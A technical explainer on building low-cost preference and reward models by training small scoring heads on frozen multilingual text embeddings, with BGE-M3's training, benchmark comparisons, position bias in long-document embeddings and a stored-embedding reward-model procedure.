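# Multilingual text embedding models as frozen encoders for low-cost preference models

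## Text embeddings, preference models and frozen encoders

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Search engines and document-sorting tools use embeddings because computers can compare lists of numbers far more quickly than passages of prose. A preference model predicts which of two texts a person would favour. Developers use preference models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several draft answers. Most preference models are large language models, and training one usually takes specialised hardware. A cheaper method leaves an embedding model unchanged and trains only a small scoring function on its embeddings. How well this works depends on what information the embeddings contain, which depends on how the embedding model was trained.

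### Embeddings and similarity

An encoder is a model that turns text into an embedding. Almost all current encoders are transformers, neural networks that split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an internal vector, called a hidden state, for each token in its context. A pooling step then reduces these vectors to one. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) sorts multilingual embedding models into two families. One builds on multilingual encoders such as XLM-RoBERTa and includes BGE-M3, a widely used open model. The other adapts generative language models, the kind behind chatbots. In a generative model, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so developers usually use the final token's hidden state, the only one that can reflect the whole text. A given model's embeddings all have the same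 length, whether the text is a sentence or a long document. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of Alibaba models whose embeddings range from 1,024 numbers for the smallest model to 4,096 for the largest.

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them. One multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

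$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one of the vectors doesn't change the similarity, because it depends only on their directions.

A small angle between two embeddings means that the texts are alike only if the encoder has been trained to place similar texts close together. Contrastive training does this using pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. The encoder embeds the question, the right passage and some wrong ones, and training adjusts the encoder's parameters to move the question's embedding closer to that of the right passage and away from the others. The wrong passages are often the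 answers to other questions in the same training batch. Where they can, developers also add "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but are not, because these train the encoder to make finer distinctions.

Developers decide which texts belong together when they choose the training data. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), lists titles paired with the bodies of their web pages, posts with their comments, and forum questions with their answers. Developers can also pair texts that share a label in a classification dataset. The Qwen3 Embedding team had a language model write about 150 million pairs, then kept roughly 12 million of the better ones for a second stage of training. Most of this data trains the encoder to capture relevance. A polite answer and a rude answer to the same question are both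 relevant to it, and the training objective doesn't require the encoder to record which one a person would prefer. The encoder may do so anyway, as a by-product of representing the text well, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

Each record in preference data is a triplet of a prompt, the response a person chose as the better of two, and the response they rejected. A reward model is a preference model that gives each response a single score. Its training data contains only choices, so training requires a way to relate scores to choices.

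The connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, derives it from the idea that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score $r$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

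where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person would choose A about 73 times in 100.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

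With the scores above, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose A and about 1.31 if the person chose B. Two equal scores give $\log 2$, so a model that has learned nothing should have a loss of about 0.693. Training adjusts the model a lot for pairs it badly misjudges and very little for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 0.73 as any other pair one point apart. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt has responses scoring 101 and 100, and another has responses scoring 1 and 0. The better response scores higher in both pairs, yet the good response to the second prompt scores 99 points below the bad response to the first. A reward model's scores therefore rank answers to one prompt, but they can't be compared across prompts or judged against a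 single cut-off without an extra step to align them. The standard measure of success, pairwise accuracy, avoids this problem. It is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred text gets the higher score, and random guessing gives 50%.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes one set of scores for everyone. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRe* that preferences vary with experience, bias and culture, so pooling everyone's choices produces a single ranking that may suit few of the people who made them. They keep the model's formula but give each person separate scores.

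### A frozen encoder with a trained head

Lambert describes the usual reward model as a whole generative language model with a small linear function, called the head, attached to the hidden state of the last token. The head returns the score. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the head together with either the language model's own parameters, often billions of them, or a small add-on such as LoRA. LoRA is a set of extra matrices that alters the model's behaviour with less computation. Further training that changes the encoder in either way is called fine-tuning. Each example has to pass through the full network, and the corrections have to pass back through it. Lambert notes that developers commonly go through the data only once because these models overfit easily.

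Training with a frozen encoder has two steps. First, the encoder converts each text in the dataset to a vector once, and the vectors are saved to a file. Second, a head is trained to map the saved vectors to scores, using the same Bradley-Terry loss, while the encoder stays unchanged. The head can be a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, a small neural network or a set of decision trees. With a weighted sum, the difference between two scores is the same weighted sum applied to the difference between the two embeddings, so training reduces to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that needs no special software.

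Heads are tiny by the field's standards. A linear head on a 1,024-number embedding has 1,024 weights. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach to reward-model research in *Reusing Embeddings*, and use a neural-network head with fewer than 600,000 parameters. The head in *OR Else* (2026) has about a million parameters and sits on a frozen language model roughly a thousand times its size. The stored embeddings are also small. A set of 10,000 comparisons contains at most 20,000 responses, and their embeddings, at 1,024 four-byte numbers each, take up about 82 megabytes. Training a head on a file this size takes seconds or minutes on an ordinary processor.

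A frozen encoder saves more computation each time the heads are retrained, because the embeddings can be reused. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Mantha (2026) embedded about 384,000 distinct exam questions and answer options with frozen language models, then tried eleven ways of training the heads on the same saved embeddings. With end-to-end training, each trial would have meant running and updating the language model again. For one encoder, IBM's Granite-4.2-3B, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) raised validation accuracy from 37.5% to 45.3%, where chance is about 25%.

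Some changes, such as changes to the input text, do require a new pass through the encoder. When Mantha wrapped each text in a prompt asking for a one-word summary before reading out the vector, the score rose from 37.5% to 50.1% with the same encoder and head settings. The head can use only the information in the vector, so if an encoder gives two responses nearly the same embedding, the head has almost nothing to distinguish them by, however many labelled comparisons it is trained on.

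### Three sources of frozen vectors

Researchers use the word "embedding" for several kinds of vectors, which causes confusion when they report results on reward models. A frozen vector may come from a retrieval-trained embedding model, a generative language model or an already trained reward model.

Retrieval embedding models, such as BGE-M3 and Qwen3 Embedding, are trained contrastively to give matching texts similar vectors. Published preference heads on such vectors are fairly rare. *TASTE* (2026) trains small Bradley-Terry heads on Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, a frozen embedding model for images and text, but the preferences are about graphic designs.

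Generative models learn their hidden states by training to predict the next token. Mantha points out that this training doesn't require the last hidden state to summarise the text, which helps explain why the summary prompt made such a difference. Sun and colleagues use hidden states from Google's Gemma-2B as embeddings, and *OR Else* uses Llama-3.2-1B. The head in *OR Else* reached a pairwise accuracy of only 60–61% on the same 8,000 comparisons used to train it. This result comes from one head on one small, compressed model, with texts cut at 512 tokens, so it doesn't settle how well the approach works. It does show that a frozen language model and a million trainable parameters don't guarantee high accuracy.

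Unlike general text embeddings, a reward model's hidden states have already been shaped by preference data. Both *LoRe* and *PerSPL* train personal heads on the last internal layer of an existing reward model. In *PerSPL* that model is Skywork-Reward-V2, which has eight billion parameters and gives 4,096 numbers per text. The method was tested on real users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. Skywork's original head, with no further training, scored 80.3% for users whose data the other methods trained on, and the best personal heads reached 83.0%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the vectors, which Skywork's end-to-end training on a large preference dataset had already shaped. This result does not justify expecting 80% from a head on BGE-M3.

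An embedding model can have the same size and vector length as a generative model. Qwen3 Embedding starts from a generative Qwen3 model and takes its embedding from the last token's final hidden state, which a reward model also uses. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the base, instruction-following and embedding versions of Qwen3 at three sizes, and at each size all three versions produce vectors of the same length. The embedding versions were much better starting points for fine-tuning to embed database records and recognise which ones described the same thing. This supports the view that the last stage of training matters, but matching records is closer than predicting preferences to what contrastive training teaches.

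### Encoding texts separately or together

A bi-encoder processes two texts separately and compares their embeddings afterwards. A cross-encoder processes them as one continuous text, so each word of one can influence the representation of each word of the other, and a contradiction in a single detail may be detectable. Because a bi-encoder embeds each text without access to the other, each embedding has to contain the information that any later comparison might need.

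Joint processing tends to be more accurate. In the record-matching study, Zhang and colleagues built both designs from the same Qwen3 models and fine-tuned them on nine datasets. The cross-encoders were consistently more accurate, though the gap narrowed with larger models. *MetaEncoder* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, also found cross-encoders ahead on multiple-choice questions at every model size tested. But separate encoding lets a system store the candidates' embeddings in advance. In the Meta tests, its response time stayed nearly constant as the number of candidates grew, while the response time for joint processing grew with the square of that number. Both teams fine-tuned their models for the task, so neither study measures the gap for a frozen encoder.

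A preference comparison involves three texts, a prompt and two responses. The usual reward model processes the prompt together with each response in turn, then compares the two scores. A frozen encoder can do the same. Xu and colleagues encode each prompt and response as a single sequence and store one vector, which can be reused in any comparison between answers to that prompt.

Embedding the prompt and the response separately means each prompt needs embedding only once, but a linear head that takes both vectors will rank responses the same way whatever the prompt. Its score is a weighted sum over the prompt's numbers plus a weighted sum over the response's numbers. When two responses answer the same prompt, the prompt's part is identical in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A neural network or decision trees can avoid this by combining the two vectors nonlinearly.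 Embedding the prompt and response together as one text can also avoid it.

Processing both responses together is a larger change. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned reward models for image and video tasks to score all the responses in one pass. With one base model, average accuracy was 64.8%, against 54.0% for scoring each response alone. With a second, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and scoring alone did better on three of the six tests, so the benefit depends on the model. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, language models picked the preferred response more often when they judged two side by side than when they graded each alone, by up to 18 percentage points. Those models were prompted to write out a verdict and had no head. Processing responses jointly also loses much of the saving from stored vectors, because ten responses to a prompt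 need only ten embeddings but form 45 pairs.

*TASTE* tests a compromise in which the encoder embeds each design separately, so the vectors stay reusable, but the head takes both vectors together and predicts which design is preferred. This version reached 61.1% accuracy, 2.8 points above the best head that scored designs singly, and was the first in the study to exceed the noise floor. However, the head does not give each design its own score, so ranking many candidates requires comparing them in pairs. Nothing in the method prevents it from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

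## How a multilingual embedding model for short and long texts is built

BGE-M3 is a good example because its developers published both the model and a detailed account of its training. *M3-Embedding* (Chen, Xiao et al., 2024) describes a single encoder designed for more than 100 languages and for texts ranging from a sentence to a document of 8,192 tokens.

### Base model and training data

The model starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder trained to fill in masked words. That training gives every token a useful hidden state but doesn't require any single vector to represent the whole text. Chen and colleagues therefore extended the input limit and trained the encoder further with RetroMAE, on 184 million texts in 105 languages. In RetroMAE, the encoder turns a partly masked text into one vector, and a small decoder is trained to reconstruct the text from that vector and a far more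 heavily masked copy. The decoder is too weak to recover the missing words from the masked copy alone, so the encoder has to store the text's content in the vector.

An encoder's last layer can drop most of the information about the words themselves if the pre-training task needs only one yes-or-no answer per token. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses encoders of this kind, such as DeBERTaV3, which learned to spot words that another model had swapped in. The paper cites a comparison in which several encoders were given the same retrieval training. DeBERTaV3-base scored 20.2 on a set of English search tasks and the older BERT-base scored 38.9, although DeBERTaV3 is the better classifier once fine-tuned.

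Contrastive training came next, in two stages. The larger stage used 1.2 billion text pairs in 194 languages. About 488 million pairs came from multilingual web pages, news and instruction data, and matched titles with body text or instructions with outputs. Another 391 million were sentences paired with their translations, which train the encoder to give the same statement similar vectors in different languages. Most of the rest were in English or Chinese.

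The smaller stage used about 1.6 million labelled examples, more than nine-tenths of them in English or Chinese. It also included 41,434 synthetic examples in 13 languages, because labelled data for long documents was scarce. To make these, Chen and colleagues picked a random paragraph from a long article, had GPT-3.5 write a question about it, and paired the question with the whole article. Because the paragraph can come from anywhere in the article, the encoder cannot reliably match the question to the article from the opening alone.

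The developers removed training stages one at a time to measure how much each contributed. They tested the resulting models on MIRACL, a set of search tasks in 18 languages. Its score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when the relevant passages are at the top of the first ten results. XLM-RoBERTa trained only on labelled data averaged 60.5. Adding RetroMAE raised the average to 66.1, and adding the 1.2 billion pairs raised it to 69.2. The pairs added 2.4 points for English and 14.3 for Yoruba, so languages with little labelled data gained the most from them.

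### Three outputs from one pass

BGE-M3 computes a matrix $H$ of hidden states for each text, with 1,024 numbers per token. Three small calculations turn $H$ into three outputs, each with its own way of scoring a query $q$ against a passage $p$.

The dense vector is the hidden state of a special token, called CLS, that stands at the start of every input. Dividing it by its length makes the product of two such vectors equal to their cosine similarity:

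$$e_q = \frac{H_q[0]}{\lVert H_q[0] \rVert}, \qquad s_{\text{dense}} = e_q \cdot e_p$$

The term weights work more like keyword search. A learned vector $W_{\text{lex}}$ turns each token's hidden state into one number, with negative values set to zero. The score multiplies the weights of each token that occurs in both texts and adds up the products:

$$w_{q,t} = \max(0,\; W_{\text{lex}}^{\top} H_q[t]), \qquad s_{\text{lex}} = \sum_{t \in q \cap p} w_{q,t}\, w_{p,t}$$

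If a token appears several times in a text, only its highest weight counts.

The multi-vector output keeps one vector per token, after multiplication by a learned matrix $W_{\text{mul}}$ and scaling to length 1. Each of the query's $N$ tokens looks for its best match among the passage's tokens, and the score is the average of these best matches:

$$E_q[i] = \text{norm}(W_{\text{mul}}^{\top} H_q[i]), \qquad s_{\text{mul}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; E_q[i] \cdot E_p[j]$$

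This is known as late interaction, because the tokens of the two texts meet only after the encoder has processed each text separately.

A preference head normally receives only the dense vector, as do the safety classifiers that researchers have built on BGE-M3. It doesn't receive the record of which exact words occurred or the separate vector for each token. For a 500-token response, the head gets 1,024 numbers instead of the 512,000 in the token vectors. This is partly to save storage. The dense vectors for 20,000 responses fit in 82 megabytes, while the token vectors would take up about 41 gigabytes at 500 tokens per response. A simple head also needs a fixed-length input, and the number of token vectors varies with the text.

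### The contrastive loss and self-distillation

BGE-M3 trains with InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss. For a query $q$, its right passage $p^*$ and a set $P'$ of wrong ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q,p^*)/\tau)}{\sum_{p \in \{p^*\} \cup P'} \exp(s(q,p)/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is any of the three scores and $\tau$, the temperature, is a small number that magnifies the differences between scores. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right passage. With one wrong passage $p'$, it simplifies to $\sigma\big((s(q,p^*) - s(q,p'))/\tau\big)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with similarities in place of reward scores. The mathematics of the two kinds of training is nearly the same, and the difference lies in the labels, which mark relevance in one case and preference in the other.

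Training three outputs on one encoder creates a conflict, because changes that help one score can harm another. Chen and colleagues handle this with self-distillation. They add the scores together, on the principle that a combination of different predictors is usually more accurate than any one of them, and use the total as a teacher:

$$s_{\text{inter}} = s_{\text{dense}} + 0.3\, s_{\text{lex}} + s_{\text{mul}}$$

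A softmax turns the teacher's scores for the candidate passages into probabilities, and each output trains to reproduce them.

This example uses invented scores and a temperature of 0.1. The query is "cat sleep", the right passage is "felines doze all day" and the wrong passage is "most cat food contains meat". The dense scores are 0.70 for the right passage and 0.60 for the wrong one. Only the wrong passage shares a token with the query. That token, "cat", has weight 0.5 in the query and 0.4 in the passage, so the wrong passage gets a term score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the right passage gets 0. The multi-vector score averages the best match for each query token. In the right passage, "cat" matches "felines" and "sleep" matches "doze", both at 0.80, so the average is 0.80. In the wrong passage, "cat" matches itself at 0.95, but the best match for "sleep" is only 0.25, so the average is 0.60.

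| Score | Right passage | Wrong passage | Probability of the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense vector | 0.70 | 0.60 | 73% |
| Term weights | 0.00 | 0.20 | 12% |
| Multi-vector | 0.80 | 0.60 | 88% |
| Teacher (weighted sum) | 1.50 | 1.26 | 92% |

Plain InfoNCE pushes every output towards 100% for the right passage. Self-distillation pushes each one towards the teacher's 92%, and the remaining 8% indicates that the wrong passage is slightly related to the query. The distillation loss is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the output's probabilities. In this example, the loss is about 0.4 for the dense vector, 2.0 for the term weights and 0.3 for the multi-vector output, so the term weights need the largest correction. The full training loss averages the InfoNCE and distillation losses. Chen and colleagues gave the term-weight loss a tenth of the weight of each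 of the other two, because $W_{\text{lex}}$ starts from random values and its early errors would otherwise dominate.

Self-distillation helped the term weights most, raising their MIRACL score from 36.7 to 53.9. The dense vector's score rose only from 68.7 to 69.2, so the pre-training and the text pairs matter far more than self-distillation for someone who needs just the dense vector.

### Batching by length

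InfoNCE works better with large batches because the other passages in the batch serve as wrong answers. Long texts make large batches harder to use because they quickly fill a graphics processor's memory. They also waste computation. The software pads shorter texts to match the longest one in the batch, so with one 8,000-token document among 100-token passages, almost all of the computation would go to padding. Developers usually cut texts short to avoid both problems, but that was not an option for a model meant to embed whole documents.

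Chen and colleagues sorted the training data by length and drew each batch from a single length group. For long texts, they also split the batch into smaller parts and encoded one part at a time, keeping the embeddings but discarding the intermediate results and recomputing them when needed. This raised the largest possible batch of 8,192-token texts from 6 to 130 per processor. The processors then shared their embeddings, so that each could use the others' passages as wrong answers. Long texts still had fewer wrong answers to train against, because the total batch size in the large contrastive stage was 9,984 for the longest group, compared with 67,200 for texts under 500 tokens.

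### Retrieval results in 2024

When BGE-M3 came out in 2024, its dense vector alone averaged 69.2 on MIRACL. The strongest earlier model in the comparison, mE5-large, averaged 66.6, and E5-mistral-7b, built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, averaged 63.4. BGE-M3 beat mE5-large in all 18 languages except Hindi. But its fine-tuning data included MIRACL's own training questions, so the result shows how it performs on a familiar kind of task.

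MKQA tests search across languages, with questions in 25 languages or regional variants and answers in English Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of questions for which an answer appears in the first 100 results. The dense vector averaged 75.1, against 70.9 for mE5-large. Its scores varied unusually little between languages, from 68.6 for Khmer to 77.4 for Dutch. On Khmer, mE5-large scored 28.1 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 33.9. In German, Danish and several other well-resourced European languages, the older models did as well or slightly better.

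| Output | MIRACL (18 languages) | MKQA (across languages) | MLDR (long documents, 13 languages) | NarrativeQA (long documents, English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense vector | 69.2 | 75.1 | 52.5 | 48.7 |
| Term weights | 53.9 | 45.3 | 62.2 | 57.5 |
| Multi-vector | 70.5 | 75.3 | 57.6 | 55.4 |
| All three combined | 71.5 | 75.5 | 65.0 | 61.7 |

On short passages, the dense vector performs only slightly worse than the multi-vector output. However, Chen and colleagues used the token vectors on MIRACL only to reorder the top 200 dense search results, which limited the possible improvement. Term weights perform poorly across languages because, for example, a question in Thai shares few tokens with an English passage.

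On long documents the order changes, and the dense vector, which is what a preference head receives, becomes the weakest of the three outputs. The term weights beat it in all 13 languages of MLDR, by 14.5 points in Chinese and 3 in Japanese. Even BM25, a keyword formula with no neural network, scored 64.1 with a standard text analyser, compared with 52.5 for the dense vector. Including long documents in fine-tuning did help, as the dense score fell to 41.2 without them.

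### Newer models and the multilingual benchmark

BGE-M3 no longer ranks near the top of the multilingual edition of MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), the usual benchmark for multilingual embedding models. The benchmark covers 131 tasks from the larger collection described in *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025). When Zhang and colleagues released Qwen3 Embedding in June 2025, BGE-M3 averaged 59.6 and the Qwen3 model of the same size averaged 64.3. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings of the best models under a billion parameters in October 2026. The table combines figures from the Qwen3 Embedding release and *EmbeddingGemma 2*.

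| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector | Average | Classification | Search | Finding translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 0.6 billion | 1,024 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 54.6 | 79.1 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 0.27 billion | 768 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1,024 | 64.3 | 66.8 | 64.6 | 72.2 |
| Harrier 270M | 0.27 billion | 640 | 66.5 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 81.5 |
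| Harrier 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1,024 | 69.0 | 73.9 | 70.8 | 82.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | not published | 3,072 | 68.4 | 71.8 | 67.7 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 70.9 | 80.9 |

The classification column is the most relevant to a preference head, because MTEB tests classification by training a small classifier on frozen embeddings. Harrier 0.6B leads BGE-M3 there by 13.5 points with the same vector length. That lead may be smaller for preference prediction, since the labels are mostly topics, intents and sentiments, and none of the tasks involves predicting which of two answers a person would choose. BGE-M3 compares best with the newer models at finding translations, where it still beats the small Qwen3 model, probably because it was trained on 391 million translation pairs.

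Among the largest models, first place has changed several times. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's model ranked first on 21 October 2025. Microsoft's Harrier family took first place in spring 2026. Microsoft reports an average of 74.3 for its largest version, which has 27 billion parameters, compared with an earlier best of 72.3. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reports 69.9 for Google's newer model, which also embeds images. NVIDIA has since announced that Nemotron-3-Embed-8B ranks first with 78.5 on RTEB, a separate search benchmark whose scores are not comparable with these averages.

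Progress among small models matters more for low-cost preference models, because running the encoder is the step that takes the most compute. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) averages 67.7 with 677 million parameters. Microsoft Research's *BitNet embedding 270M* stores each weight in 1.58 bits and scores 66.3, almost the same as the uncompressed Harrier of that size. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 so that the first part of each vector can be used as a shorter embedding. Keeping 256 of its 768 numbers lowers the classification score from 63.0 to 61.9 and the search score from 60.8 to 58.7. A head on the shorter vector has a third as many weights to learn, which could help when there are few labelled comparisons.

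The newer recipes keep the contrastive loss, and most start from a generative language model. BGE-M3 is trained on its own outputs, whereas the small models tend to learn from a larger one. EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained in its early stages to reproduce the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, and Jina's model learned from Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss to ignore a supposedly wrong passage if it scores more than 0.1 above the right one, since it is probably a correct answer that nobody labelled. Qwen3 Embedding and EmbeddingGemma 2 both accept a short instruction with the text, such as a note that the task is classification. Changing the instruction later means embedding the data again.

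Small gaps on the leaderboard mean little, because the order of the models depends on how the scores are combined, as *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* points out. EmbeddingGemma 2 beats its predecessor by 61.4 to 61.2 when every task counts equally, but loses by 53.8 to 54.3 when every type of task counts equally. Some models have also trained on data similar to the test. In the leaderboard that The Decoder reproduced in *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*, the largest Harrier has a "zero-shot" share of 78%, meaning that it had trained on data related to about a fifth of the tasks. NVIDIA's 2025 model has a share of 99%, so part of Harrier's advantage may come from training on similar data. Even with these caveats, BGE-M3 is behind the newer models in these comparisons. It trails EmbeddingGemma 2 by only about two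 points, but the others by roughly five to fifteen. It is still in use, and Hugging Face's *Bekko Embedding* (2026) lists it among the current multilingual options below 600 million parameters.

### What one vector loses as the text grows

An embedding model represents a long text with as many numbers as a short one. If the model averages its token vectors, a 20-token sentence makes up a fifth of the average in a 100-token text and a hundredth in a 2,000-token text. Measurements suggest that a model that uses the CLS token's vector instead mostly gives more weight to the opening of the text, although it could in principle give more weight to the important passages.

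Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six unrelated Wikipedia articles into one document and compared its embedding with that of each article. They repeated this with many orderings of the same articles, so any effect of position had to come from the encoder rather than the content. One of their two encoders, mGTE, closely resembles BGE-M3 in design. Both are multilingual, accept up to 8,192 tokens and use the start token's vector as the embedding. With three German articles, mGTE's document embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the first article and 0.43 with each of the others. With English articles the decline was much smaller, from 0.75 to 0.70 and 0.64. The other encoder, jina-v3, averages its token vectors but also favoured the first article, with similarities of 0.79, 0.51 and 0.46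 in English and 0.86, 0.40 and 0.36 in German.

Other studies found the same pattern with different methods. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents and measured how far the embedding moved. Across eight models, an insertion at the start lowered the similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than the same insertion at the end. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, compared whole texts with their parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the similarity was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. This is weaker evidence than the reshuffled articles, because writers often summarise a text in its opening, and a good embedding of the whole text should then resemble that of the opening.

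The training data is a likely cause of the bias toward the beginning of a text. *Dwell in the Beginning* (Coelho, Martins and colleagues, 2024) followed one retrieval model through training and found that it already favoured the beginning after contrastive pre-training, and that fine-tuning made this worse. A title usually matches the first lines of its article, so an encoder can do well on pairs of titles and articles without giving the rest of the article much weight. Chen and colleagues noticed this in their news data and shuffled segments within some texts, but with a probability of only 0.2%. Schuhmacher and colleagues found that the start token in mGTE attends most to the first 128 tokens, which accounts for part of the bias but not all of it.

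These effects matter for preference models because chatbot answers are often long, and what makes one better or worse may come late, such as a wrong final result or a warning in the last paragraph. An embedding that underweights late text can still capture the topic, which tends to run through all the sentences, but it may miss a stance that rests on a few words. Encoding the prompt and response as one text also gives the favoured opening position to the prompt, which is the same for both responses. If German answers lose more of their later content than English ones, a preference head may score them on less information. Nobody in these studies trained such a head, so the size of the harm is unknown.

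Information that has little influence on cosine similarity may still be in the vector, because cosine similarity treats every direction alike, while a trained head can put a large weight on a small difference. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, trained small heads on frozen embeddings to predict how an action changes a described situation. Each input began with the problem and the goal and ended with the facts that varied. On problems seen in training, the head using BGE-M3 ranked the correct next situation in the top five of 128 candidates at least 99.5% of the time. The test was easy, since predicting no change reached 74% on three of the domains, but the result suggests that information from the end of a long text can survive in the vector. MPNet, an older encoder that accepts only 384 tokens, scored near zero on the two domains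 with long descriptions, probably because it cut off the decisive facts.

Some remedies leave the encoder's parameters unchanged. Chen and colleagues inserted an extra CLS token every 256 tokens and averaged the results. This raised the long-document score from 41.2 to 45.0 in a version of BGE-M3 fine-tuned without long documents. Schuhmacher and colleagues evened out the start token's attention across the text. This greatly reduced the advantage of the opening in mGTE but required a second pass through the encoder. In mixed-language documents, it also led later English articles to outweigh a first article in another language. A larger change is to keep one vector per token. Hugging Face's *mDenseOn with the mLateOn* compares a single-vector model with a per-token model of the same size, trained on the same data. The per-token model transferred far better to languages outside that data and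 had the best results on MLDR. However, a per-token model again requires more storage, and it needs a head that can handle inputs of varying length.

The studies of position bias by Schuhmacher and colleagues cover only models built on multilingual encoders. Qwen3 Embedding and Harrier take their vector from the last token instead, so their bias could be weaker or could favour a different part of the text. Any of these models can be tested by embedding a sample of long responses, changing only the final paragraph of each, and checking whether the head's score changes.

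## Training a reward model on stored embeddings

In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues give a full procedure for training and testing a reward model on stored embeddings.

### From prompts to a trained head

The prompts come from two Anthropic datasets, each with about 40,000 training prompts. Helpful contains requests for assistance, and Harmless contains attempts to draw out harmful answers. The procedure has six steps.

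1. A language model writes 10 responses to each training prompt and 500 responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. Sun and colleagues repeated this with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B.
2. Gemma-2B turns each prompt and response, joined as one text, into a vector of 2,048 numbers.
3. An existing reward model, known as the golden reward model, scores every response. Its scores stand in for human judgement.
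4. A program picks pairs of responses to the same prompt and marks the one with the higher golden score as preferred, except for a share of deliberate errors.
5. The head trains on the vectors and labels of these pairs.
6. The trained head scores all 500 stored responses to each test prompt. The main measure is the golden score of the response that the head ranks first, a method of selection called best-of-500.

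The errors in the fourth step imitate human annotators, who make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the forerunner of the 2025 paper, give the formula

$$P(\text{correct label}) = \sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two golden scores and $\beta$ is the annotator's reliability. For a gap of 1, the label is correct 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 99% of the time if $\beta$ is 5.

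The stored arrays are large but fit on a laptop's disk. At four bytes per number, the arrays for one task and one response-writing model take up the following space.

| Responses | Number of vectors | Gemma-2B (2,048 numbers each) | BGE-M3 (1,024 numbers each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40,000 × 10 | 3.3 GB | 1.6 GB |
| Test | 2,000 × 500 | 8.2 GB | 4.1 GB |

Sun and colleagues tried two kinds of head. One is a three-layer neural network with 256 units in each hidden layer. With 2,048 inputs, its first layer has 2,048 × 256 weights and 256 offsets, or 524,544 parameters. The second layer adds 65,792 and the last adds 257, for a total of 590,593. BGE-M3's shorter vectors would halve the number of weights in the first layer and reduce the total to 328,449. The other head is LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before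 it.

Storing embeddings of the test responses saves even more computation than storing embeddings of the training responses. Sun and colleagues estimate that a typical best-of-500 experiment, with three response-writing models and two tasks, requires six million passes through a conventional reward model. With a two-billion-parameter model, these passes take more than 100 hours on a V100, an older data-centre graphics processor. A head scores one task's stored test embeddings in about a minute.

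### Comparison with fine-tuned reward models

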